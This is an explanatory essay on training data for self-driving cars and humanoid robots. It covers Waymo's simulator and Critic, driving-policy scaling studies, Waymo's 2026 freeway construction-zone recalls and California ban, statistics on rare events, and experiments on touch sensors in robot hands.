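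Genie 3 produces video, but Waymo's cars also need lidar. Waymo therefore trained the model further to turn what it had learned from flat video into the three-dimensional measurements Waymo's lidars would return. For an elephant in the road, the new model produces both the camera image and a matching cloud of lidar points. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention simulated radar, although the real cars depend on radar in thick fog.

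Engineers can control the scene in three ways. They can change the car's own driving, for example to test whether a Waymo that gave way could safely have gone first. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as snow or a different time of day. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo would have sensed at that place, so Waymo, which relies on lidar, can use footage from cars without it.

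This looks like a large step towards simulating most of what can happen on a road, but the public evidence is mostly a set of impressive clips. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Long scenes are also harder to keep stable, and Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for them.

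Dolgov explained in 2024 that a simulator needs realistic sensor readings, road users that behave like real ones, and events that occur at known, realistic rates. The clips are evidence mainly about the sensor readings. A simulated elephant can look right but move unrealistically. Waymo also can't learn from simulating elephants how often its cars will encounter one in Phoenix, which it would need to know to estimate how safe its cars are there.

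### The Waymo Critic

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and its simulator covers tens of billions. People can't review all of it, so Waymo built an AI system called the Critic to evaluate the driving. It checks for danger, broken traffic laws, and smaller faults such as uncomfortable braking.

When Waymo flags poor driving on a real road, it generates better ways of handling the same situation and adds them to the training data. It then tests the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone. If the new version also passes Waymo's safety review, the company deploys it to its cars. Separately, Waymo trains the driving software in simulation using reinforcement learning.

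Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the software would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo derives the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model has learned something wrong, such as what a row of cones means, the software may make the mistake, the simulator may not show its consequences and the Critic may not detect it. Expert reviewers offer some protection, as does a separate system in the car that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Driving on real roads is still the most independent check, and Waymo accepts that no amount of simulation can replace driverless experience.

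### Why the physics is manageable

Driving simulators can use fairly simple physics. The Waymo scaling study represents each road user as a box and each action as a small shift of that box across a flat map. A car on a dry road is predictable enough for this to work. Its tyres stay on the ground and mostly roll in the direction they point, and engineers have spent decades measuring how tyres grip. The predictions become less accurate near the limits of that grip, such as on ice.

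A simulated test normally ends when the car hits something. If the car touches a cyclist, the run has failed, and the simulator doesn't need to calculate how the bonnet bends or where the bicycle lands. One of Waymo's generated scenes shows a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The simulator has to produce realistic sensor readings of the water, but it doesn't need to work out how a car would float, because the car should not drive in.

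A household robot's simulator can't stop at the first touch, because contact is part of the job.

Other road users are harder to simulate than tyres, but every driving log shows how real people moved and reacted, so driving companies can train simulated road users on data they already have. Contact forces in a kitchen are harder to learn this way because a video of someone stacking plates does not record them.

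### What more hours of driving buy

Driving data is so easy to collect that a company might hope to solve driving by collecting more of it. Several groups have tested this idea by training models with increasing amounts of data and computation, measuring progress with open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, researchers compare the path a policy proposes with the path a human took, and the car never follows the proposed path. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the policy's decisions, so each decision affects the situations the car faces next.

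Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models at Waymo, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. Prediction error fell as a power law with training compute, flattening slightly towards a floor. The best use of ten times the compute was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same compute, which suggests that driving requires a lot of data relative to model size.

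After a short extra round of training to follow a route, the models that had been trained with more computation also failed in fewer scenarios in closed-loop tests.

NVIDIA's results were less encouraging. Naumann and colleagues trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and tested them in places not in the training data. The open-loop error kept falling, but slowly, and doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of the three-second path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or less than 3%. By their estimate, reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. A larger network helped much more than extra data, matching the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours.

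In closed-loop tests on two highway routes with little traffic, the average distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, and stayed at around a kilometre even with 32 times as much. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute this to drift, since the models had never learned to return to the middle of the lane.

This does not flatly contradict Waymo's finding, because the two companies' models worked from different inputs. Waymo's models received a list of positions and speeds. NVIDIA's learned from real images but had to interpret a simulator's artificial ones. That difference could have hurt their performance, although varying the training images did not fix the problem. They also saw only the current image. Waymo's study is probably the better guide to what a serious self-driving company can expect. NVIDIA's shows that a model's open-loop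 error can fall even when the model still cannot keep a car on the road.

Two other studies suggest that the gains from adding ordinary demonstrations diminish first in safety. Zheng and colleagues trained on up to four million clips, about 30,000 hours, and found that performance followed a power law with the amount of data in open-loop tests but not in closed-loop ones. With more data, the simulated car kept getting better at navigating and making progress. Its safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, but their improvement slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips.

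*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the performance of policies trained by imitation levelled off after about 20,000 short scenes. Policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator used at most 10,000 scenes, but had far fewer collisions and covered 99% of the distance to their goal. Policies seem to learn more from each recording by practising in closed loop than by copying the recorded driving.

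To examine what the policies had learned, Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read other vehicles' future positions from each network's internal activity. Networks trained on more data were better at ignoring distant cars, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous car too late. Some policies drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. These policies had apparently learned to use the surrounding traffic as a cue without learning which cars mattered.

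### Why a few rare clips can beat many ordinary ones

To test whether it matters which clips a company adds, Zheng and colleagues increased the number of clips from two types of scenario that their model handled badly, while keeping the total at two million. Doubling these rare clips reduced the error in those scenarios by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling them reduced it by 22.8% to 32.9%.

The extra clips numbered only in the hundreds or thousands. By the power law that Zheng and colleagues fitted to their data, doubling the whole dataset would cut the average error by about 12%. For a scenario that the car handles badly, a few thousand well-chosen clips may therefore help about as much as two million random ones. The comparison is rough because the 12% is an average over all scenarios. The experiment also covered only two scenario types and measured only open-loop error, which the closed-loop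 results give good reason to distrust. Still, the finding fits with Dolgov's remark that counting miles or hours is not enough, because the model has to learn about rare cases from the data.

Most of Tesla's 30 billion manual miles a year are nearly worthless as training data, but they are very useful for finding a few thousand examples of a rare situation, such as an awkward merge. A humanoid company that pays for every hour of data has no comparable collection to search, so it has to decide in advance which rare situations to stage.

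## Waymo's freeway closure failures of 2026 and the rare cases of driving

Finding rare situations in a driving archive helps only if the car then learns to handle them. In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, even after the company updated its software to prevent it. These failures are a good test of the premise that only a limited set of things matters on a road.

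### What happened on the freeways

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's defect report to the regulator NHTSA, describes failures that began in Phoenix. Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones there in one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

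Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall, a software update, covered 3,871 vehicles. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

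On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV told KQED that these incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions dating from May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). When the order became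 public on 17 November, Waymo said it had paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that this recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month, Waymo's only remedy was to stay off freeways. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the update for it on 6 November.

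The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the agency has given no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Its good overall crash record doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeway driving.

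### How short the lists are

Judging by public driving datasets, a car has to tell apart few kinds of object. The Waymo Open Dataset, first released in 2019, labels four kinds in its lidar data: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. nuScenes, from the company now called Motional, labels 23, including traffic cones, barriers, construction workers, construction vehicles, police officers and police cars. Its standard detection test uses only ten kinds.

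No list can name everything that might fall off a lorry, so nuScenes has a debris class for anything left on the road that is too big to drive over safely. *Occ3D* (2023), a benchmark built on both datasets, divides the space around the car into small cubes and tests whether software can tell which are occupied. Its "general object" class is broader than debris and covers anything solid that fits no named class. A class like this can help a car avoid objects it can't identify, such as a sofa.

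Lists of dangerous events are short too. In 2007 Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa sorted American police-reported crashes for NHTSA by what the vehicles were doing just before the crash. Their 37 scenarios include running a red light, approaching a stopped vehicle from behind and a final category for "other".

These lists support the idea that driving is bounded, but the crash list covers only situations that led to crashes. None of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall involved a crash, so a company that tested its cars only against the 37 scenarios could easily miss this kind of failure.

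### Familiar objects, unfamiliar meaning

Cones, patrol cars and lanes were all familiar to Waymo's software. What it got wrong was what they meant together.

A row of cones has large gaps in it. On a straight stretch of road, American guidance allows the gap in feet to be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph that is 130 feet, or about 40 metres, and a car is around five metres long. Software that treats each cone only as an obstacle will find plenty of room to drive between them. A human driver understands that the row marks a boundary and that the empty lane beyond it must not be used for overtaking.

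The patrol cars on Highway 280 were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This gives crews time to clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. Hogan was confused on first encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. Judged by its motion alone, the patrol car is a slow, erratic vehicle that is often sensible to pass.

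Waymo's other recent recalls follow a similar pattern. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the hand-signal recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car's sensors had evidently detected the instruction, but its software needed to keep acting on it.

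School buses caused a related problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early. Most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo deployed its fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes cars that could detect a flooded road and slow down but not stop.

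In the bus and flood cases, the car detected what mattered and began to respond correctly. The freeway closures are less clear, since Waymo accepts that its software may have failed to recognise some construction zones. But the car has to infer a construction zone from cones, signs, workers and the behaviour of other drivers, whereas it can pick out a bicycle directly from camera images.

There are 33,649 ways to choose five of nuScenes' 23 kinds of object, not counting differences in where the objects are, how they are moving or what happened a minute earlier.

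A defender of the premise could reply that the list needs only one more attribute, whether each lane is open or closed. If that attribute is correct, the right action is easy to choose. Sometimes another person can supply it. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes new rules that let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

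This is a good reply for planned closures and for emergencies that officials have had time to report, but it doesn't help a car that arrives before the message does. No sensor measures whether a road is closed, so the car has to infer it from evidence that can take many forms.

The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Driving involves short lists of objects and sensible actions, but choosing between the actions can require understanding what people are trying to do. Household robots have this problem too, for example when someone leaves a pan in the sink to soak, and they also have to deal with a longer list of objects.

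Waymo therefore needs recordings of whole scenes, long enough to include the signs before the closure and the patrol car's earlier movements, with labels showing which lanes were open. Thousands more pictures of cones would probably not help much. Waymo's existing sensors can record the full scenes.

### A dataset of rare cases

Waymo had already published a dataset of difficult driving scenes for other researchers to use. *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that frequency is a share of driving time, a company would need at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving to collect 12 hours of such situations by chance.

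Its categories have mostly everyday names, including construction, special vehicles, debris on the road and cars cutting in. The clips are rare because of details such as where the cones stand or what a cyclist does next.

Each segment gives the software views from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a general route instruction. The software proposes a path for the next five seconds. The usual open-loop measure is the distance between this path and the human driver's, which can be unfair in an unusual situation. If a branch blocks half the lane, stopping and steering around it may both be reasonable, but a path halfway between them would hit the branch.

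Waymo therefore asked people to score several possible paths for each scene. A proposed path gets the score of the rated path it most resembles, minus points if the two differ too much. This measures judgement better, but like any open-loop test it can't show whether software that wrongly enters a closed lane would recover.

### How many miles it takes to show that something is rare

Waymo will eventually need to persuade the DMV that its next fix works. A period without incidents is some evidence that it does, and a simple formula measures how strong that evidence is.

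Suppose an event happens at an average rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving N miles without the event is close to e^(−rN). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as three per million miles after a million miles without a failure.

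Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was at least as safe, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

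Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the smaller figure, but they include at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Counting that death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the Waymo was not at fault.

However, it makes more sense to count closures than miles, because most miles don't contain a closed lane. To show that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 closures in a row correctly. That is manageable for a company that can send test drivers to roadworks, and simulation can add more closures if they are as varied as real ones.

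The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. All of Waymo's cars run closely related software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. The incidents came in clusters: five on 19 April, seven cars on 18 May and three on 5 November. A hundred Waymos passing the same row of cones are much closer to one test than to a hundred. The 3,000 closures would have to be in different places and have different layouts, and any substantial change to the software would weaken the evidence from earlier closures.

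Shared software also has the advantage that a correction reaches every car, which is not possible with human drivers. In June Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in 13 days.

### Why new kinds of event keep appearing

The rule of three applies to an event that somebody has thought to count. A long tail also contains unforeseen events, and more driving may reduce their number only slowly.

In a simple model, the most common kind of surprise happens once every 1,000 miles, the second most common a quarter as often, the third a ninth as often, and so on endlessly. After a million miles, a fleet will have met about 56 kinds and will meet a new one roughly every 36,000 miles. After 100 million miles, it will have met about 560 kinds and will meet a new one about every 360,000 miles. Driving 100 times as far makes new kinds only ten times rarer. If the fleet is covering three million miles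 a week at that point, it will still meet about eight new kinds every week.

If each kind is instead half as common as the one before, the fleet will have met about 18 kinds after 100 million miles, and it can expect to drive nearly 70 million more before it meets another. At three million miles a week, that would take more than five months.

The most common surprise is the same in both examples, which differ only in how quickly the rest become rare. The slow decline is called a heavy tail. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a heavy tail limits the usual method of driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it. Each fix removes one rare event, but most of the remaining risk comes from events that are each too rare to have occurred yet.

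Nobody has published enough data to say exactly which curve driving follows, and the answer also depends on how finely one sorts the events. If "entering a closed freeway lane" is a single kind of event, Waymo encountered it in April and failed to fix it in June. If a closed ramp, a row of cones and a traffic break are three kinds, each may have needed its own fix. The regulator's view is closer to treating them as one kind. Treating them as three probably describes the engineers' problem better, but it isn't much of an excuse, since freeway construction is common.

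A policy that generalises could handle many rare events without a recording of each. Hogan didn't need to have seen a traffic break before, because knowing what police lights usually mean was enough. Waymo's vision-language model is meant to supply this kind of background knowledge, but the November incidents suggest that the company can't yet rely on the model.

### What limits the damage

Robotaxi companies can start service before their cars can handle every rare case. They can restrict where the cars go, have them stop when the software's confidence is low, and have people help remotely.

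The restriction is called an operational design domain: the places, roads and conditions in which a company allows its cars to drive themselves. In California, the DMV has to approve it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with another state regulator, records that in November 2025 the DMV let the company expand into more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. A company can also shrink its domain, so when freeways proved too difficult, Waymo could withdraw from them and keep operating on city streets.

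Stopping works well on those streets, where a car that can't interpret the scene can usually pull over. On a freeway, a car that stops in a moving lane becomes a hazard. The spring update therefore slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone, which reduces the danger and gives the software more time to interpret the scene.

It also gives people longer to help. A Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker, who checks the camera views and answers or suggests a path. The worker doesn't steer, and the car's software decides whether the suggestion is safe. At 65 mph a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so a worker who needs that long to understand a scene will often answer too late. Remote assistance is much better suited to a car that has already stopped.

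Remote help also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no basis for requesting it. Waymo's spring remedy partly addressed this by adding ways to identify planned closures before a car reached them and by giving remote staff more ability to help after a car entered one. The autumn incidents show that these measures were not enough.

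Humanoid companies can use all three methods, and already do when they keep a robot inside an enclosure. Stopping safely is harder for some humanoids. A robot on two legs may fall if its motors switch off, and a robot that freezes while carrying a pan of hot oil is still a hazard.

### Ordinary cases come first

Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer who previously led robotics research at Google, said in an interview that driving teams are working on rare cases, while general robotics is still working on ordinary ones.

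That difference changes which data are worth collecting. Waymo has to search its recordings for exceptions, but a household robot that often fails to load a dishwasher can still learn from an ordinary hour of loading dishwashers. Its developers can see several mistakes in an afternoon, so they don't need a special system to find them.

Testing also takes much less time at this stage. By the rule of three, about 300 successes in a row would show that the robot fails less than once in 100 attempts. At five minutes an attempt, that takes 25 hours. But the result applies only to that job, with similar dishes and a similar machine, and a general-purpose robot would need comparable evidence for a great many other jobs.

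## The anaesthetised fingertip experiment and the sensors a robot hand needs

Two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies human touch at Umeå University in Sweden, show the same woman lighting a match. In one, she takes a match out of the box and lights it in about seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised and she takes about four times as long. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), she repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box and can't pick up one that has fallen on the table. When she does get hold of a match, she fumbles to turn it the right way round.

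She could still see, and could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. The two videos show only one person, who might have improved with practice and did light the match in the end. But controlled studies confirm that people handle objects differently when they lose some feeling. *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* reports that numbing some fingers reduced the maximum grip force of the whole hand, including the fingers that still had feeling. In *Role of Tactile Noise in the Control of Digit Normal Force*, people lifted an object with rubber thimbles on some of their fingers, and the covered fingers gripped harder.

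Humanoid companies need to know whether robot hands have the same problem, because the answer determines what they should record.

### What fingertips measure

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. There are four types:

- Meissner endings respond to small, quick deformations of the skin, such as those at the start of a slip.
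- Merkel endings respond to steady pressure and to edges.
- Pacinian endings detect vibrations of roughly 40 to 400 hertz, even when these reach the hand through a tool.
- Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches.

Further sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

The brain uses these signals to decide how hard to grip. To lift an object of weight W between a thumb and one finger, a person has to squeeze with a force of at least

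N = W / 2μ

where μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and object. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, the smallest squeeze that will hold it is also 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.25, the minimum doubles to 5.9.

People usually grip only 10–40% harder than the minimum, although they can't know μ exactly before they touch the object. A slippery surface excites the Meissner endings more strongly on first contact, and the grip begins to adjust about a tenth of a second later. According to research reviewed in *Dexterous manipulation*, the receptors also signal how secure a grip is before anything slips. If a finger slips anyway, the hand tightens its grip and keeps it tighter.

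Touch also corrects wrong guesses about weight. Someone who expects 800 grams but lifts 200 will pull too hard, and the object will leave the table early. The Pacinian endings detect the moment it leaves, and the brain cuts the lift short. If the object is heavier than expected, that signal doesn't arrive on time, and the person pulls gradually harder until it does.

### Why Brooks thinks video is the wrong data

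Machine learning has been very successful with speech, images and text. Brooks argues that in all three cases, people already had good ways to capture the signal and knew which parts of it to keep. He is responding to the many engineers who conclude from these successes that they should collect a lot of data and let a neural network work out the rest.

Speech recognition software typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. If a listener can follow a compressed call, the compressed signal must contain everything needed to recognise the words. Image recognition starts with a grid of pixels and a network designed to recognise a cat equally well anywhere in the picture. Language models start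 with writing, which people invented to store and transmit language, and split it into pieces from a standard set of about 50,000.

Touch has no such tradition. People have never had a technology that records what a hand feels and replays it to another hand, so they haven't been able to learn which parts of the signal matter. Brooks therefore argues that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data," and thinks that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people at work, are probably making an expensive mistake.

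Brooks has a commercial interest in this debate. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and some investors have asked him why it bothers to build them when humanoids will soon take over.

The history is a good reason to expect difficulty, but three successes with well-understood signals don't prove that learning fails when the signal is poorly understood. Networks trained for vision may also help with touch. Researchers can turn a touch sensor's readings into a picture and process it with a network already trained on ordinary photographs. This worked well in the Toyota experiment described below.

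### What people can do by sight

Many useful jobs require little touch sensing. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on why robots can already fold towels and T-shirts. Folding requires little force, a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres, and a camera can show whether the robot is holding the cloth. Many robots also have a wrist camera, which can show a sponge bulging between the fingers or a plug tilting as it meets the socket.

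Teleoperation can test whether camera images are enough for a job. Surgeons ran something close to this test for about two decades with the da Vinci robot, made by the American company Intuitive. The surgeon watches a video image at a console and moves hand controllers that steer small instruments inside the patient. On earlier models, surgeons could not feel how hard the instruments were pressing, so they learned to judge force from how tissue and thread moved, a skill known as visual haptics.

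The da Vinci 5, launched in the United States in March 2024, can use instruments that measure pushing and pulling at their tips and relay the forces to the surgeon's hands. Intuitive (2026) announced European approval for these instruments in September.

In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (Servais, Rashidi and colleagues, 2024), 29 surgeons with little robotic experience stitched artificial models and pig tissue. They all used the same instruments, but a random half had force feedback switched on. That group applied an average of 1.96 newtons, compared with 2.53 for the others, and made half as many errors (0.44 per exercise instead of 0.88), but was not significantly faster overall.

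Experienced surgeons show a similar pattern. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons, who had typically done hundreds of robotic operations. The median force was 1.79 newtons with the feedback off and 1.32 newtons on the highest setting. The surgeons chose their own settings, so some of the difference may come from which surgeons chose each setting and for which operations. Both studies had co-authors from Intuitive, and neither shows that patients recover better with feedback.

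In surgery, sight can be enough for delicate work, but people work more gently when they can also feel force. The da Vinci 5 still doesn't relay grip force or anything like the feeling in a fingertip, so the studies provide little evidence about either.

Surgery is also a weaker precedent for robots than it first appears. A meta-analysis of 56 studies, cited in *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, found that feedback reduced forces and improved accuracy, and that inexperienced surgeons benefited most. A newly trained robot is more like a beginner than an experienced surgeon. But even a beginner has spent a lifetime touching things, which helps them judge from an image how hard an instrument is pressing, and a robot that has learned only from video lacks that experience.

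### The same robot with and without touch

The most direct way to measure what touch adds is to train the same kind of policy on the same demonstrations with and without touch readings, as several groups did in 2026.

In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) at the Toyota Research Institute put a cheap touch pad on each of the two fingers of a robot arm's gripper. They trained policies on about 200 successful demonstrations of each task and tested them in 1,000 attempts. For three tasks, they switched the touch pads and the wrist camera on and off separately. The robot always had two other cameras, one showing the scene and one giving a first-person view.

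| Successes in 60 attempts | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Inserting a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

Across the three tasks combined, the robot succeeded 19% of the time with neither a wrist camera nor touch, 43% with the camera, 67% with touch and 62% with both. Touch adds less when the camera is on, so the camera clearly supplies some of the same information, but touch still adds 17 to 22 percentage points.

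In two tasks, the robot did slightly worse with both a camera and touch than with touch alone. This may be chance, since Yang and colleagues trained each policy only once. If it isn't, the training must be at fault, because a policy with both could match the touch-only score by ignoring the camera.

Touch helped much less when the cameras already showed everything important. The robot placed a rigid block correctly in 15 of 25 attempts with or without touch. With a sponge, touch raised its successes from 19 to 22.

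In another experiment, touch clearly helped even though the robot always had a wrist camera. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, had a robot turn and insert a test tube, wipe a blackboard and put a peg in a hole. It succeeded in 52 of 90 attempts with vision alone and 71 of 90 with touch added. The test tube task improved most, from 14 to 23 successes out of 30, and the peg task least, from 20 to 23.

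Qin and colleagues also gave the policy one part of the touch signal at a time. It succeeded 67 times with only the sideways stretching of the sensor's surface, and 60 times with only the shape and depth of the contact. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it makes sense, because sideways stretching shows when an object is being dragged across the fingertip.

In *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026) replaced the images from a camera on the robot's hand with images from touch sensors. The average success rate over four real tasks rose from 39.6% to 54.2%, and the rate for one of them, drawing lines with a marker, rose from 8% to 39%. Surprisingly, touch barely helped the robot find the heaviest of three identical-looking boxes, raising its success rate from 47% to 50%.

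The choice of sensor also matters. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested six sensors on a robot that had to pick up a can without knowing whether it was empty or full of marbles. Each policy made 20 attempts. Touch raised successes from 13 to 18 with a $27 contact microphone and from 10 to 15 with a $5 liquid-metal sensor, but successes fell from 19 to 16 with a $965 camera-based sensor.

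The policy behind the 19 used only ordinary cameras, but the expensive sensor was still mounted on the fingers. With the $5 liquid-metal sensor mounted instead, the camera-only result was 10. A sensor can apparently improve a robot's grip just by having a better surface or shape, so comparing a robot with touch sensors to one with bare fingers would be misleading.

These experiments make a good case for touch in jobs where the contact is hidden or has to be sustained. They don't prove that cameras alone are insufficient, because a policy trained on more than 200 demonstrations might do better with the same images. They also don't show that cameras and touch together are sufficient. With touch and no wrist camera, Toyota's robot still failed a third of the time across the bag, plug and whiteboard tasks.

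### How touch sensors work, and how long they last

The sensors in these experiments measure different things. A camera-based sensor is a soft gel pad with lights and a small camera behind it. When an object presses into the gel, software can work out the shape of the dent from how the light falls on it. If the gel contains a pattern of dots, their movement shows how far the surface has stretched sideways.

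A resistive sensor measures how pressure changes the electrical resistance of a material. Toyota used pads of this type, which cost about $35 each and measure pressure at several hundred points, but not sideways force. A magnetic sensor contains small magnets in a soft material and detects their movement when something presses on it. It measures force in all directions, but at only a few points. A contact microphone samples vibrations 44,100 times a second but can't measure or locate a steady force.

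None of these sensors does everything skin does. The microphone is most like the Pacinian endings, and the pressure pad is most like the Merkel endings. Even the $965 sensor takes at most 120 readings a second, which is too few to capture the faster vibrations people feel.

Soft surfaces also wear out. In *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation* (Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson, 2026), a machine pressed a probe into fingertip sensors 45 times a minute with a force of 39 newtons. The surface films on two commercial camera-based sensors broke after 25 to 35 minutes, or roughly 1,100 to 1,600 presses. All nine copies of a new design from MIT still worked after at least five days. In a sanding test, the commercial films lasted less than 30 seconds, and the new film lasted two to three hours.

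These tests are deliberately harsh and don't show how long a sensor would last in a kitchen. But they suggest that durability is a solvable problem, at least for this kind of sensor. The new fingertip also wears out gradually and has a replaceable snap-off cartridge. Fitting more sensors into a fingertip is harder. Newman notes that some companies have fitted thousands into one robot fingertip, but none of these fingertips can yet withstand heavy use.

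A sensor's readings can also change long before it breaks. *OpenTac* (2026) describes pressing a resistive sensor for ten hours. The sensor's response to the same force rose gradually for about two hours, then settled. Temperature and how hard something pressed a moment earlier also affect the readings of such sensors.

### Why touch data is hard to pool

Two different cameras take similar photographs of the same mug, but one touch sensor may output a single number and another a sound recording. Even two sensors of the same type can give different readings if one has a stiffer gel or a rounder surface. Yang and colleagues found that the baseline reading varied when they replaced one of their pads with another of the same model.

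Researchers have tried to get round this by training general-purpose models on touch data from many sensors. Murooka and colleagues tested seven pretrained models on their four real tasks. The best raised the average success rate from 54.2% to 67.4%, but three did worse than an ordinary image network. More training data did not guarantee a better result. T3, one of those three, had learned from more than three million data points from 13 sensors, while the best model had learned from about 460,000 images.

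*Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026), a review, lists transfer between sensors and data reuse among the field's five main unsolved problems. Waymo can train a new car on recordings from an older one because both measure distance in metres, but a humanoid company that changes its fingertips may have to discard or laboriously convert much of its touch data.

### What a missing channel costs

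This is a reason for a company to wait for better sensors before recording touch. But if touch proves necessary, nobody can add it later to recordings made without it.

Suppose half the glasses in a collection of videos are wet, as in the earlier example, and nothing in the picture shows which. A person who grips 25% harder than necessary squeezes the dry ones with 3.7 newtons and the wet ones with 7.4. A model trained to predict the force from the video minimises its average squared error by predicting the midpoint, 5.5 newtons. A wet glass needs at least 5.9, so a robot using that prediction will drop it, and training on more videos of the same kind would not change the prediction.

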